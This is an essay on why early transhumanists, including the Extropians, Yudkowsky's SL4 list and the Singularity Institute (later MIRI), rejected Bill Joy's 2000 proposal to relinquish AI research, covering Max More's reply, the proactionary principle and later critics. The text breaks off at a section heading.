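# Transhumanist hopes and the early rejection of a halt to AI

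## The proposal to give up AI research, and the people who rejected it

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome aging and other limits of the human body and mind. It became an organised movement around 1990, largely in California and over email. Its members were discussing artificial intelligence (AI) that could outthink humans when few other people took the idea seriously, and some came to believe that such an AI might cause human extinction. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a computer scientist from outside the movement, described a similar fear in *Why the future doesn't need us* and concluded that humanity should give up the technology. Most transhumanists rejected his proposal. The same small circle went on to start much of the research on AI risk, and one of its organisations, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since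 come to advocate a halt.

### Joy's essay

Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and software he wrote as a student grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In the essay, published in *Wired*, he traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to gain something close to immortality by merging with machines. He then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots eventually to succeed us. Joy had always regarded such ideas as science fiction, but recent progress in molecular electronics changed his mind. He now thought that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that this could be enough for an intelligent robot.

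Joy named three technologies as too dangerous to pursue freely: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines and materials atom by atom) and robotics, under which he included AI. He singled them out because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might keep multiplying after its makers had lost control of it. Joy had spent twenty-five years working on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst takes down the network, and he expected it to do far more damage in the physical world. He thought the danger was greater still because the new technologies would mainly require knowledge, so a small group or a single person could cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need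 large programmes.

Joy considered two alternatives. One was to settle space quickly, but this would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the settlers. The other came from Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous. Drexler wanted to build protective nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy replied that such a shield could itself attack the biosphere. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This would restrict research as well as products.

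Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States had abandoned them unilaterally because, by his account, they take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy wanted a similar verification system for the new technologies, on a scale nobody had attempted, with checks on computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.

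A ban on AI research may not be workable by Joy's own standard. He wrote that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, and he admitted that his three technologies do not divide cleanly into military and commercial uses. He also wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies without saying which AI research would have to stop, so it is difficult to say how much of the field he would have given up.

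Joy granted that the three technologies together could cure many diseases and significantly lengthen the average life, but he did not think near immortality was worth a serious risk of extinction. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put that risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, a self-described optimist, who gave humanity only a better than even chance of surviving. He also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be themselves, or human in any sense we understand. Readers who hoped to live as machines had much more to lose from relinquishment than Joy did.

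### Vinge and the vocabulary of the debate

Many of those readers already had a different picture of the danger, in which intelligence mattered more than self-replication. It came mainly from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in people closely linked to computers, or in human brains improved by biologists. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

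The singularity, in this usage, is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the future in ways that can't be predicted now. Vinge reasoned that such minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds, so each generation would arrive sooner than the last. He took the core of this argument from the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Later writers mostly use the term "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field.

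A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Max More, a British-born philosopher who did more than anyone to found the transhumanist movement, describes the appeal in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), where he writes that posthumans would no longer suffer from disease, aging and inevitable death. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought that phrase into use shortly after Joy's essay, but the idea already appears in Vinge.

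Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible outcome, though not necessarily the most frightening one. He thought attempts to confine a superintelligence would fail. He thought strict built-in rules would fail too, because they would make a machine less capable and competition would favour less restricted versions. Yet he dismissed prohibition in a few lines, writing that each advance in automation brought such a great economic, military or artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is more an assertion than an argument. The only prohibition he mentioned came from a novel, whereas Joy could point to real treaties.

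In the same paper, Vinge imagined a world of "benevolent gods" and remarked that he might wish to become one of them. Because he thought nobody could stop the singularity, he asked how people might set its initial conditions, and he recommended more work on combining human and machine intelligence. Seven years before Joy wrote, one of the most influential texts in this circle already contained the fear of extinction, the hope of a posthuman life, the belief that bans would fail and the idea of steering the technology instead.

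### Four overlapping groups

The Extropy Institute was the oldest of the groups. "Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy and stood for growth in intelligence, order and vitality. More and Tom Bell started a magazine called *Extropy* in 1988 with a first printing of 50 copies. According to the Extropy Institute's closing letter, *Support our future* (2006), they formed the institute in 1990, but Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) gives 1992. The email list, which opened in 1991, mattered more than the magazine or the institute, and Bostrom credits it with introducing many people to transhumanism in the mid-1990s. In *Extropy Institute information* (1997), a notice to the list, More wrote that the institute's goals included using technology to extend life, augment intelligence, move off-planet and develop AI.

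Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, reported in his critical portrait *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the vast majority of the group wanted to abolish government or come close to it. Such people would probably have objected to Joy's inspection system whatever they believed about AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and a regular on the Extropians list, was nineteen when he started a smaller list for people he called Singularitarians. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* that its members were interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible". The rules excluded discussion of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and he directed people who wanted to argue about that back to the Extropians. His SL4 mailing list, short for "Shock Level Four", covered transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. Its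 first message was sent in February 2000, two months before Joy's essay appeared.

On 27 July 2000, less than four months after Joy asked researchers to stop in his essay, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, the institute stated in its tax filings for its first years that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI built to be, and to remain, benevolent. The institute, which has been called MIRI since January 2013, later became the organisation most closely associated with the fear of AI.

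Bostrom's circle was the more academic wing of transhumanism. He and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly, as Bostrom recalls, to make transhumanism respectable and free it of the "cultishness" that critics saw in the earlier groups. Its membership still largely overlapped with the Extropians. That April Bostrom announced the association's founding declaration on the Extropians list, and in the same message he asked members to comment on his working definition of transhumanism (Bostrom 1998, *Transhumanist Declaration*). Max More contributed to the association's long FAQ, as did Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden and another regular on the Extropians list.

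Brian Atkins was posting to the Extropians by December 1997 (Atkins 1997, *Re: WIRED 6.01/Technocracy R.I.P.*). In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its server for SL4's first live chat. The Singularity Institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, according to the Timelines wiki. In *A double feature on the extropians*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent Extropians.

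These organizations were very small. When a British reporter visited in 1995, the Extropy Institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment and was barely covering its costs. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the email list. The magazine had several thousand subscribers, by Goertzel's account. The Singularity Institute had three founders and did not name an executive director until 2004.

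The groups' size and overlap affect how much their agreement shows. If Extropians, SL4 members, the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's association all rejected Joy's proposal, that is closer to one community's opinion than to four independent judgments. Most of the messages in which the community first formed its views are also lost, although those from around the time of Joy's essay survive. The Extropians list was at first open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else, and nobody archived the early years, as a member told a dismayed Yudkowsky in an exchange preserved in *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999).

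### The puzzle

People who thought AI might kill everyone rejected the proposal not to build it. Max More answered Joy in print, and members of both mailing lists argued about Joy's essay. The rejection persisted. Thirteen years later, More wrote that even the transhumanists most worried about extinction, unlike Joy, still supported strong but cautious technological progress and believed that attempts to block it would only increase the risks. More was a party to the dispute, so he was partly describing his own side's reasons.

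The puzzle does not apply equally to everyone in the circle. Moravec, whom Goertzel calls an Extropian hero, told an interviewer in 1993 that humans would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket, and he did not seem troubled by it. Someone with that view had no reason to want a halt. Yudkowsky is a harder case because his opinions were changing. The Timelines wiki dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to 2000–2003, so his hurry in 1999 may need no special explanation. That still leaves unexplained why he went on trying to build a superintelligence after he had seen the danger.

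These people may have rejected a halt because they wanted the benefits they expected from advanced AI, above all an end to aging and the chance of a posthuman life, and a halt would have postponed or forfeited them. Another possible explanation is that they believed no halt could last, so giving up the research would only leave it to someone less careful.

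## Two explanations for the rejection: values and feasibility

The reason someone gives for a decision may differ from their motive. Vinge said he rejected prohibition because someone else would get the technology first. His wish to become a god may have been his motive, since a person with that wish might reject a ban whether or not it would work. A stated reason is a rationalisation if the person reached the conclusion on other grounds and would have kept it even after losing the argument.

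People usually believe their own rationalisations, so the early transhumanists' evident sincerity is only weak evidence that doubts about feasibility were their real reason for rejecting a halt. But even if every member of the Extropians list had doubted Joy's plan only because they wanted to live forever, the plan might still have been unworkable.

### Four hypotheses

At least four accounts of the refusal fit both the transhumanists' hopes and their doubts about a halt:

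- Disbelief in feasibility was enough. They would have supported a workable halt, whatever it did to their hopes.
- The values were enough. They would have refused a halt even if they had expected it to work.
- Each was enough alone. Changing their minds about feasibility would not have changed their answer, and neither would taking away their hopes.
- The values made them readier to believe a halt impossible. Their disbelief decided the matter, but they would have judged the obstacles less severe if they had wanted the plan to succeed.

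Some people may have needed both reasons to reject a halt. Someone could give a halt a one-in-five chance of working and think that too low to justify the losses from delay. The explanation may also differ from person to person. Moravec, for example, had little need to consider whether a ban could hold, because his values already gave him reason to reject one.

### When a halt is worth attempting

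A simple rule helps to keep the two factors apart. Let V be the value of a good future and count a catastrophe as zero. If work continues and the risk of catastrophe is r0, the expected value is (1 − r0) × V. An attempt at a halt changes the risk to r1 and costs D, the good that people lose because the technology arrives later. Its expected value is (1 − r1) × V − D. The attempt is therefore worth making if

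(r0 − r1) × V > D

In this inequality, r1 is the risk after an attempted halt, which may fail or backfire, rather than after a successful one. Someone who thinks a ban would achieve nothing sets r1 equal to r0, so the left side is zero however large V is. Someone who thinks a ban would move the research to less careful people sets r1 above r0, which makes the left side negative.

D also applies to the attempt. A halt that collapses within a month delays almost nothing, so D would be close to zero too. Futility alone is therefore a fairly weak objection, because it makes an attempt pointless but not harmful. The objection that an attempt would backfire is much stronger, and Vinge made that kind of objection.

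Greater hopes raise both V and D, because a catastrophe would destroy the same good future that a delay would postpone. If D is a fixed fraction d of V, then V cancels and the rule becomes r0 − r1 > d. In that case, the strength of the reason to reject a halt depends on the share of the good future that a delay would forfeit, and people with greater hopes don't have more reason to reject one on that account.

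That share depends heavily on whose good counts. On the impersonal view, possible future lives count no matter who would live them, so a civilisation that might last millions of years loses little by starting ten years late. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, in this case those alive now. Some of them would die during the delay, mostly from aging, and would lose everything they had hoped for.

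The invented numbers below show how hope can strengthen the case for or against a halt. In every row, an attempted halt lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent, so the gain is 5 percent of V.

| Whose good counts | Hopes | V | Gain from lower risk | D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who may ever live | Modest | 100 | 5 | 8 | Continue |
| Everyone who may ever live | Strong | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | Attempt a halt |
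| People now alive | Modest | 100 | 5 | 3 | Attempt a halt |
| People now alive | Strong | 300 | 15 | 30 | Continue |

In the impersonal case, most of the extra value lies in lives that would begin long after the delay, so V grows tenfold while D grows only two and a half times, and strong hopes favour waiting. In the person-affecting case, the hope is for an end to aging. Because of the delay, people who die before the treatments arrive lose all the extra years, so D grows tenfold while V only triples, and strong hopes favour going ahead.

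People who hope for more from the future also have more to lose if an attempted halt backfires. If the attempt would raise the risk from 20 to 21 percent, a person whose V is 100 expects to lose one unit by trying, and a person whose V is 1,000 expects to lose ten, not counting any loss from delay. Someone with very large impersonal hopes may therefore care more than anyone about whether a halt would work, and a person's transhumanism alone doesn't show whether their values inclined them toward or against a halt.

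### Four tests

The most direct evidence is what people said they would do if a halt could work. If someone said they would still refuse it, their values were enough to make them reject a halt, although doubt that it could work might have been enough too. People who said they would accept a workable halt were, by their own account, rejecting it because they thought it wasn't feasible.

Yudkowsky came close to answering this question in November 2021, when an anonymous questioner asked him whether the outlook was grim for technical or for social reasons. He said technical, and added that even a few cooperating governments could not stop somebody else from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at more or less any intellectual task, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars. The questioner replied that this sounded like a coordination problem. Yudkowsky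 said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but that Earth would never do so. He seems to have regarded stopping as sensible for a better-coordinated civilisation. But it is easy to approve of an option one thinks is unavailable, and the exchange took place two decades after Joy's essay.

If many people with the same values wanted delay, the values alone can't have caused the rejection. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies to critics who use that acronym for transhumanism and six related movements. It compares Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Both men assume that human minds are not unique, that AI is among the technologies that will determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Yudkowsky now wants an indefinite pause, while Andreessen holds advocates of delay responsible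 for the deaths of people AI could have saved.

Their disagreement is good evidence that a shared vision of the future does not determine which policy a person supports. It is weaker evidence about values as a whole, because two people can share the vision and still weigh present and future lives differently. They would then disagree about D, which differs between the two halves of the table.

If people without transhumanist values also thought a halt impossible, that would count against the idea that transhumanist hopes produced the disbelief. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who once belonged to this community and now opposes it, may be an example. In the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), Torres said that the race to build AGI had gained so much momentum that it "appears impossible to stop". This is only modest support, because Torres was describing an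 industry with billions of dollars behind it, and the same article ends by discussing how to stop the race. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one. Someone who doubted in 2000 that a halt was possible, and who had no interest in a posthuman life, would be much better evidence.

The remaining test is whether people who kept their hopes began to ask for a halt once they thought it more workable. That would suggest that doubts about feasibility had been holding them back. MIRI's later advocacy of a halt is the obvious case, but beliefs rarely change one at a time. If the same people also came to think the danger much greater, the rise in r0 could have led them to support a halt with no change in their view of feasibility. It's also possible that their values were enough to rule out a halt when the risk looked small, but not when it looked large.

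### Critics who blame the ideology

The best-known case for a values explanation is a 2024 paper by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism adds the settlement and re-engineering of space to the transhumanist programme. Rationalism is the community Yudkowsky founded around better reasoning. Effective altruism tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future. In the Truthdig conversation *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle.

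According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideologies "drive the AGI race", although not everyone who works on AGI holds them. They rely on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and projects, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They trace the bundle to early twentieth-century eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute that Gebru founded, is a little more cautious and says that a framework rooted in eugenics motivates much of the goal of building AGI.

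The word "drive" covers two claims, one about influence and one about motive. There is considerable evidence of influence. In the Salon article, Torres recounts that Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference called the Singularity Summit in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they cofounded the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis followed Thiel home after the event to ask for money, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. Legg had also contributed to the SL4 list. Torres concludes that without the people who feared AGI there would probably be no race to build it.

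That conclusion seems too strong. Gebru herself says in the Truthdig conversation that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, came from outside the bundle. Their field had existed for decades before it merged with companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the bundle's enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015, long after the early transhumanists rejected Joy's proposal.

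The evidence about motive is harder to interpret. Torres asks why people who fear extinction would take part in the race, and the Salon article gives the example of Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype. Tallinn was among the first to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. He had also invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for its competitor Anthropic in 2021. One would expect this behaviour equally from someone who wants utopia and from someone who thinks that AGI is coming anyway and that careful people should build it. Torres offers the second explanation, writing that many of these people believe somebody will build AGI eventually, so it might as well be them.

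The claim that the values were enough faces another difficulty. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says that the people who fear AGI and those who want to accelerate it imagine much the same future, with digital minds, space colonies and immortality. They differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. If Torres is right, the disagreement is largely about r0, and the shared ideology can't explain why only one camp wants a halt.

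The science journalist Adam Becker makes a related argument in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. The book opens with Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, including perfect health and immortality, as Henry Farrell notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). In *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, Becker traces the singularity back through science fiction to apocalyptic Christian movements and describes a religion of technological salvation in which AI plays the part of God. The believers he criticises also regard their transhumanist future as inevitable, according to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*.

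The fourth hypothesis predicts that combination, since a person who longs for a future may find it easy to think that nothing can prevent it. However, finding hope and a belief in inevitability in the same people doesn't show which produced the other. Someone who first became convinced that superintelligence was coming would have good reason to start hoping it would turn out well. Becker agreed in Tech Policy Press' *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* that his target is the vision of the future that tech billionaires promote. Billionaires have commercial reasons to dislike a halt, and the members of a small mailing list in 2000 mostly lacked such reasons.

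Brennan objects that Torres treats the bundle as a single creed, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the dispute over priorities is mostly factual, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. A reviewer of Becker's *More Everything Forever*, excerpted on Book Marks, welcomed the book but doubted that most technologists are as blinkered as Becker sometimes suggests. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman shares the critics' disapproval but describes both camps as sincere. If he is right, those who warn of extinction may still be rationalising, but their warnings are not simply a cover.

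### Retrospectives from people who worried about AI

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) addresses more directly why people rejected a halt, because Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had spent months asking colleagues about it. She found that people worried about extinction tended to dismiss slowing AI without much thought. Their reasons included the danger of losing an arms race, the difficulty of coordinating with other countries, and the fear of alienating friends who worked on AI. Some thought a delay would only mean dying a few years later, and others thought advanced AI would reduce other existential risks.

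Grace listed separately some motives that people would be less ready to endorse. One was the prospect of dying "on the cusp of a utopian eternity". A later arrival would mean this for the present generation even if it did little harm to posterity, which is the difference between the two halves of the table. Grace reports that this motive came up in conversation or seemed to be at work. Her report is probably the best direct evidence that the hope had some effect on people who feared AI.

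Several of the other motives Grace lists have no connection with immortality. People disliked looking like Luddites, enjoyed the intellectual project of creating minds, and felt uncomfortable about obstructing someone else's work. Some associated slowing AI with sabotage or terrorism. An explanation based on values therefore has to include temperament and friendship as well as the hope of a posthuman life.

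Grace also noticed a double standard. Her colleagues had been prepared to spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, but they considered it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people. She called this a "can't do attitude" and compared it to a friend who answers an invitation to the beach with one small obstacle after another, perhaps because they don't want to go. She said Yudkowsky would have given up on AI safety in 2005 if he had treated technical obstacles the same way.

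People might scrutinize the two kinds of problem unevenly if their values had made them more willing to believe that a halt was impossible, but there is also an innocent explanation. People who are good at mathematics and programming may be more confident about technical problems than political ones, and the many libertarians among the early Extropians had an additional reason to expect little from governments. Grace described her observations as a view through a "one-person window", and her conversations took place two decades after most transhumanists had rejected Joy's proposal.

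She also questioned the size of D. Narrow medical AI might do a lot for longevity without the danger of AGI, in which case a halt to general AI would postpone less of what transhumanists wanted. If she is right, people with strong personal hopes could have supported a selective halt while giving up less than they assumed. She acknowledged that others disagree.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in these discussions, has raised the same puzzle about the whole field. He observed that for roughly its first twenty years, until 2022, AI safety was almost united behind trying to build a safe superintelligence and gave little thought to coordinating a pause. He asked for counterexamples, and the closest he had found, apart from his own posts, was a 2013 essay by the researcher Brian Tomasik on international cooperation. Even Tomasik suspected that MIRI's kind of research was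 more valuable.

One participant answered by citing Joy's essay and recalled that Joy, Moravec and Kurzweil had debated it at Stanford before about 500 people, so the option was well known. Another attributed the silence to three assumptions that people may have held without stating them. The first was that computing power would not be a bottleneck, so a ban would have had to cover far more than a few large data centres. The second was that AI would improve so suddenly that the public would never have years to use capable systems and become alarmed. The third was that publicity would attract more people to the dangerous research.

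All of this evidence favours the feasibility explanation, but it comes from community members explaining their own side's record. Dai was not satisfied with it, and pointed out that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, shared none of these assumptions, and that views like Christiano's spread through the field during the 2010s. No significant advocacy of a pause followed. People could still have doubted that a pause was feasible for other reasons, such as the popularity of scientific progress with voters and businesses, but these assumptions cannot be the whole explanation.

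Another reply was that a pause makes little sense until there is a race to oppose. Dai listed things people could have done earlier, including admitting that alignment research might fail, discussing the obstacles to a pause, and building institutions that could support one. This may be the most informative part of the exchange, because someone who wanted a halt and merely thought it infeasible had a reason to study how to achieve one, and hardly anyone seems to have done so. Fear of publicity might explain some of that neglect, but it would not have stopped people from thinking about the problem in private.

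## Max More's reply to Bill Joy and the proactionary principle

Max More replied to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, which the Extropy Institute put on its website on 7 May 2000, about a month after Joy's essay appeared. More argued that relinquishing the technology could not work and, separately, that it was unethical. He also said what he would choose if relinquishment did make humanity safer. He mentioned a further objection, that an attempt would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but left it for another essay.

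### Why More thought relinquishment could not work

Joy had written as if humanity could agree to hold back. More replied that six billion people would never give up technologies that promised them enormous benefits and military power. Governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on the technologies Joy feared, and he thought that coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia.

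More acknowledged that Kurzweil had already made this objection. He also accepted Kurzweil's milder alternative, "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which developers give up particular dangerous designs but not whole fields. Drexler, for example, recommended nanomachines that would soon stop working without an ingredient rare in nature. But More expected less careful developers to ignore even these limits. A partial halt would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should speed up their research to have defences ready.

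More therefore thought that attempting a halt would make catastrophe more likely. His reasoning applies better to engineered germs than to AI. Scientists who understand a germ can look for a vaccine, but a superintelligence might escape even careful developers. Racing to build it first would also leave them less time to learn how to control it.

More took this danger seriously, and considered genetic engineering insignificant compared with runaway AI and nanotechnology. He mainly answered that people should absorb each advance in computing into their bodies and organisations, so that machine intelligence would become part of them and not a rival. This would work only if people could keep up with machines that were improving without them, and More offered little evidence that they could.

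### Why More thought it unethical

More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal had argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists, so people should bet on belief, which requires little sacrifice and may win them eternity in heaven, while disbelief gains them little and risks hell. In Joy's version, extinction replaces hell and relinquishment replaces belief. More accepted the form of the argument, writing that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it could drastically reduce the odds of extinction with little sacrifice. But he objected that Joy had set up the wager unfairly, because relinquishment had almost no chance of success and would require great sacrifice.

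The comparison is a little unfair to Joy. Pascal's argument is notorious because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt. Joy had cited an estimate of 30 percent or more for the risk of extinction, which is high enough to take seriously without infinite stakes.

More argued that relinquishment would do harm, and he began with the billions of people who suffer from illness, injury and hunger. He expected the new technologies to relieve much of this, and implants were already restoring some people's hearing and sight. He answered Joy's fear of extinction by writing that humans were already dying out "one by one", and he called aging and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He predicted that later generations would be horrified that crowds had protested against modified crops but had never demonstrated for anti-aging research. In his view, anyone who held the technologies back would be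 complicit in the deaths. A few years later *The Proactionary Principle*, on the life-extension site Fight Aging!, made the same charge, that relinquishment leads to "millions of avoidable deaths from disease and aging".

The phrase "serial extinction" equates the deaths of individuals, one after another, with the end of the species. On a person-affecting view the two are similar, since everyone now alive dies either way, although extinction would kill most of them much sooner. On an impersonal view they are very different, because extinction also prevents future generations from existing.

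More also gave little reason to think that ending aging required AI. He expected most of the cures to come from genetic engineering and nanotechnology. His argument is therefore much stronger against Joy's full proposal than against the selective halt that Grace later suggested.

### "Mere survival"

Near the end of the essay, More quoted a passage from Nietzsche in which life declares that it would rather perish than stop overcoming itself. He then wrote that he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that even if relinquishment "improved our odds of survival", it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress.

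This is unusually direct evidence of More's motives. By his own account, his values were enough to make him refuse a halt, whether or not it would work. He also believed that attempting one would increase the danger, which would have been reason enough for most people to refuse. His case therefore best fits the hypothesis that either reason alone was sufficient. The values he named here were knowledge and growth, so the wish to live longer does not fully explain his refusal.

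The remark is limited evidence even of More's own views. He didn't say whether it would matter how much the odds improved, for example from 50 to 51 percent or from 50 to 99. His comments on Pascal suggest that it would, since he was willing in principle to make a small sacrifice for a drastic reduction in risk. The two statements are consistent if he thought that giving up whole fields of knowledge could never be a small sacrifice. He did not discuss a ten-year pause, which would only delay the search for knowledge. The remark was also easy to make, because he put the chance of successful relinquishment at practically zero and did not expect to face the choice.

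More left the remark out when he addressed journalists. In the institute's press release of 18 May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), he said that relinquishment would not promote survival and was unethical. He named Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as allies, along with "a growing roster of transhumanist thinkers". Their support shows that they rejected Joy's proposal, but not that they would have accepted a lower chance of survival for the sake of knowledge, because someone who cared only about survival could have agreed with the first half of More's essay and ignored the second.

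### The precautionary principle

Four years later More turned his objections into a general rule for decisions about technology. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, a family of rules about what to do when an activity might cause harm but scientists are not yet sure whether it will. Many environmental treaties already included the precautionary principle, which More traced to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*.

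*The Proactionary Principle*, the first public draft of More's alternative to the precautionary principle, distinguished a weak form of that principle from a strong one. The weak form covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such threats.

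The strong form of the precautionary principle covers any threat of harm, serious or not. The Wingspread statement of the late 1990s calls for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Max More also described an extreme version, which forbids every new technology until scientists can prove it will do no harm.

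More objected that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst case for a new technology but assume that restrictions are harmless. He said they also overlook natural dangers and the technology's benefits, and force innovators to prove that their inventions are safe. He claimed that wide use of the principle in the past would have left people without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This is plausible for the extreme version of the principle but much less so for the Rio version, which limits precautions to cost-effective ones.

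In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses a related objection, that the precautionary principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on how one interprets it. Few people would deny that a government may sometimes act before it is certain, but a rule against every possible harm would also forbid many precautions, since they have their own risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists two other complaints, that such principles are too vague to guide action and that they encourage irrational fear.

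### The proactionary principle

More wrote the proactionary principle after the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004, where the keynote participants included Kurzweil and the aging researcher Aubrey de Grey. Its starting point is that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, More set out ten component rules, which come to roughly the following:

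1. Protect the freedom to innovate. People who want to restrict a technology carry the burden of proof.
2. Use objective and explicit methods, with disinterested experts and someone to argue the opposite case.
3. Consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose by abandoning the technology.
4. Take account of everyone whom the decision may affect.
5. Keep the method as simple as the other rules allow.
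6. Deal with immediate, known and more certain threats before remote, hypothetical and less certain ones, and with irreversible harms before passing ones.
7. Restrict an activity only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. Make the restriction proportionate and narrow, and if the activity has benefits, give less weight to harms that people could adapt to.
8. Respect differences in values, and let people make their own trade-offs where feasible.
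9. Judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones, and count the benefits of technology in full.
10. Return to the decision later, while there is still time for effective and affordable correction.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side that carries it loses by default. In that case, the strong precautionary principle delays the technology, while More's rule allows it to proceed.

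The other main difference is that More wanted decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, so that a medicine nobody was allowed to develop would weigh as heavily as a medicine that injured people. Econlib (2007), an economics site, praised him for this and called the underlying idea opportunity cost, the value of whatever one gives up by choosing something else. Anyone considering a halt would therefore have to count D, the losses caused by the delay.

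The wording kept changing. The first draft had seven rules. Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), gave the number of rules as nine but listed ten. That November, More (2005) posted *The Proactionary Principle* to the institute's email list for comment, with a new rule about respecting trade-offs between different people's values. The 2008 version introduced a one-sentence summary: "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." It also added that restrictions should be as narrow as possible and that the later review should come soon enough to correct mistakes.

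When More published the principle in the 2013 anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, he had reduced its ten rules to five. He moved the burden of proof into a preamble, where it still fell on those who wanted restrictions, and kept the instruction to estimate lost opportunities. His main addition was that the producer or user responsible for a harm should make restitution. He also mentioned extinction through superintelligent AI, and wrote that people should discuss such risks but not become so obsessive about them that they joined the supporters of the precautionary principle.

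### A drug trial

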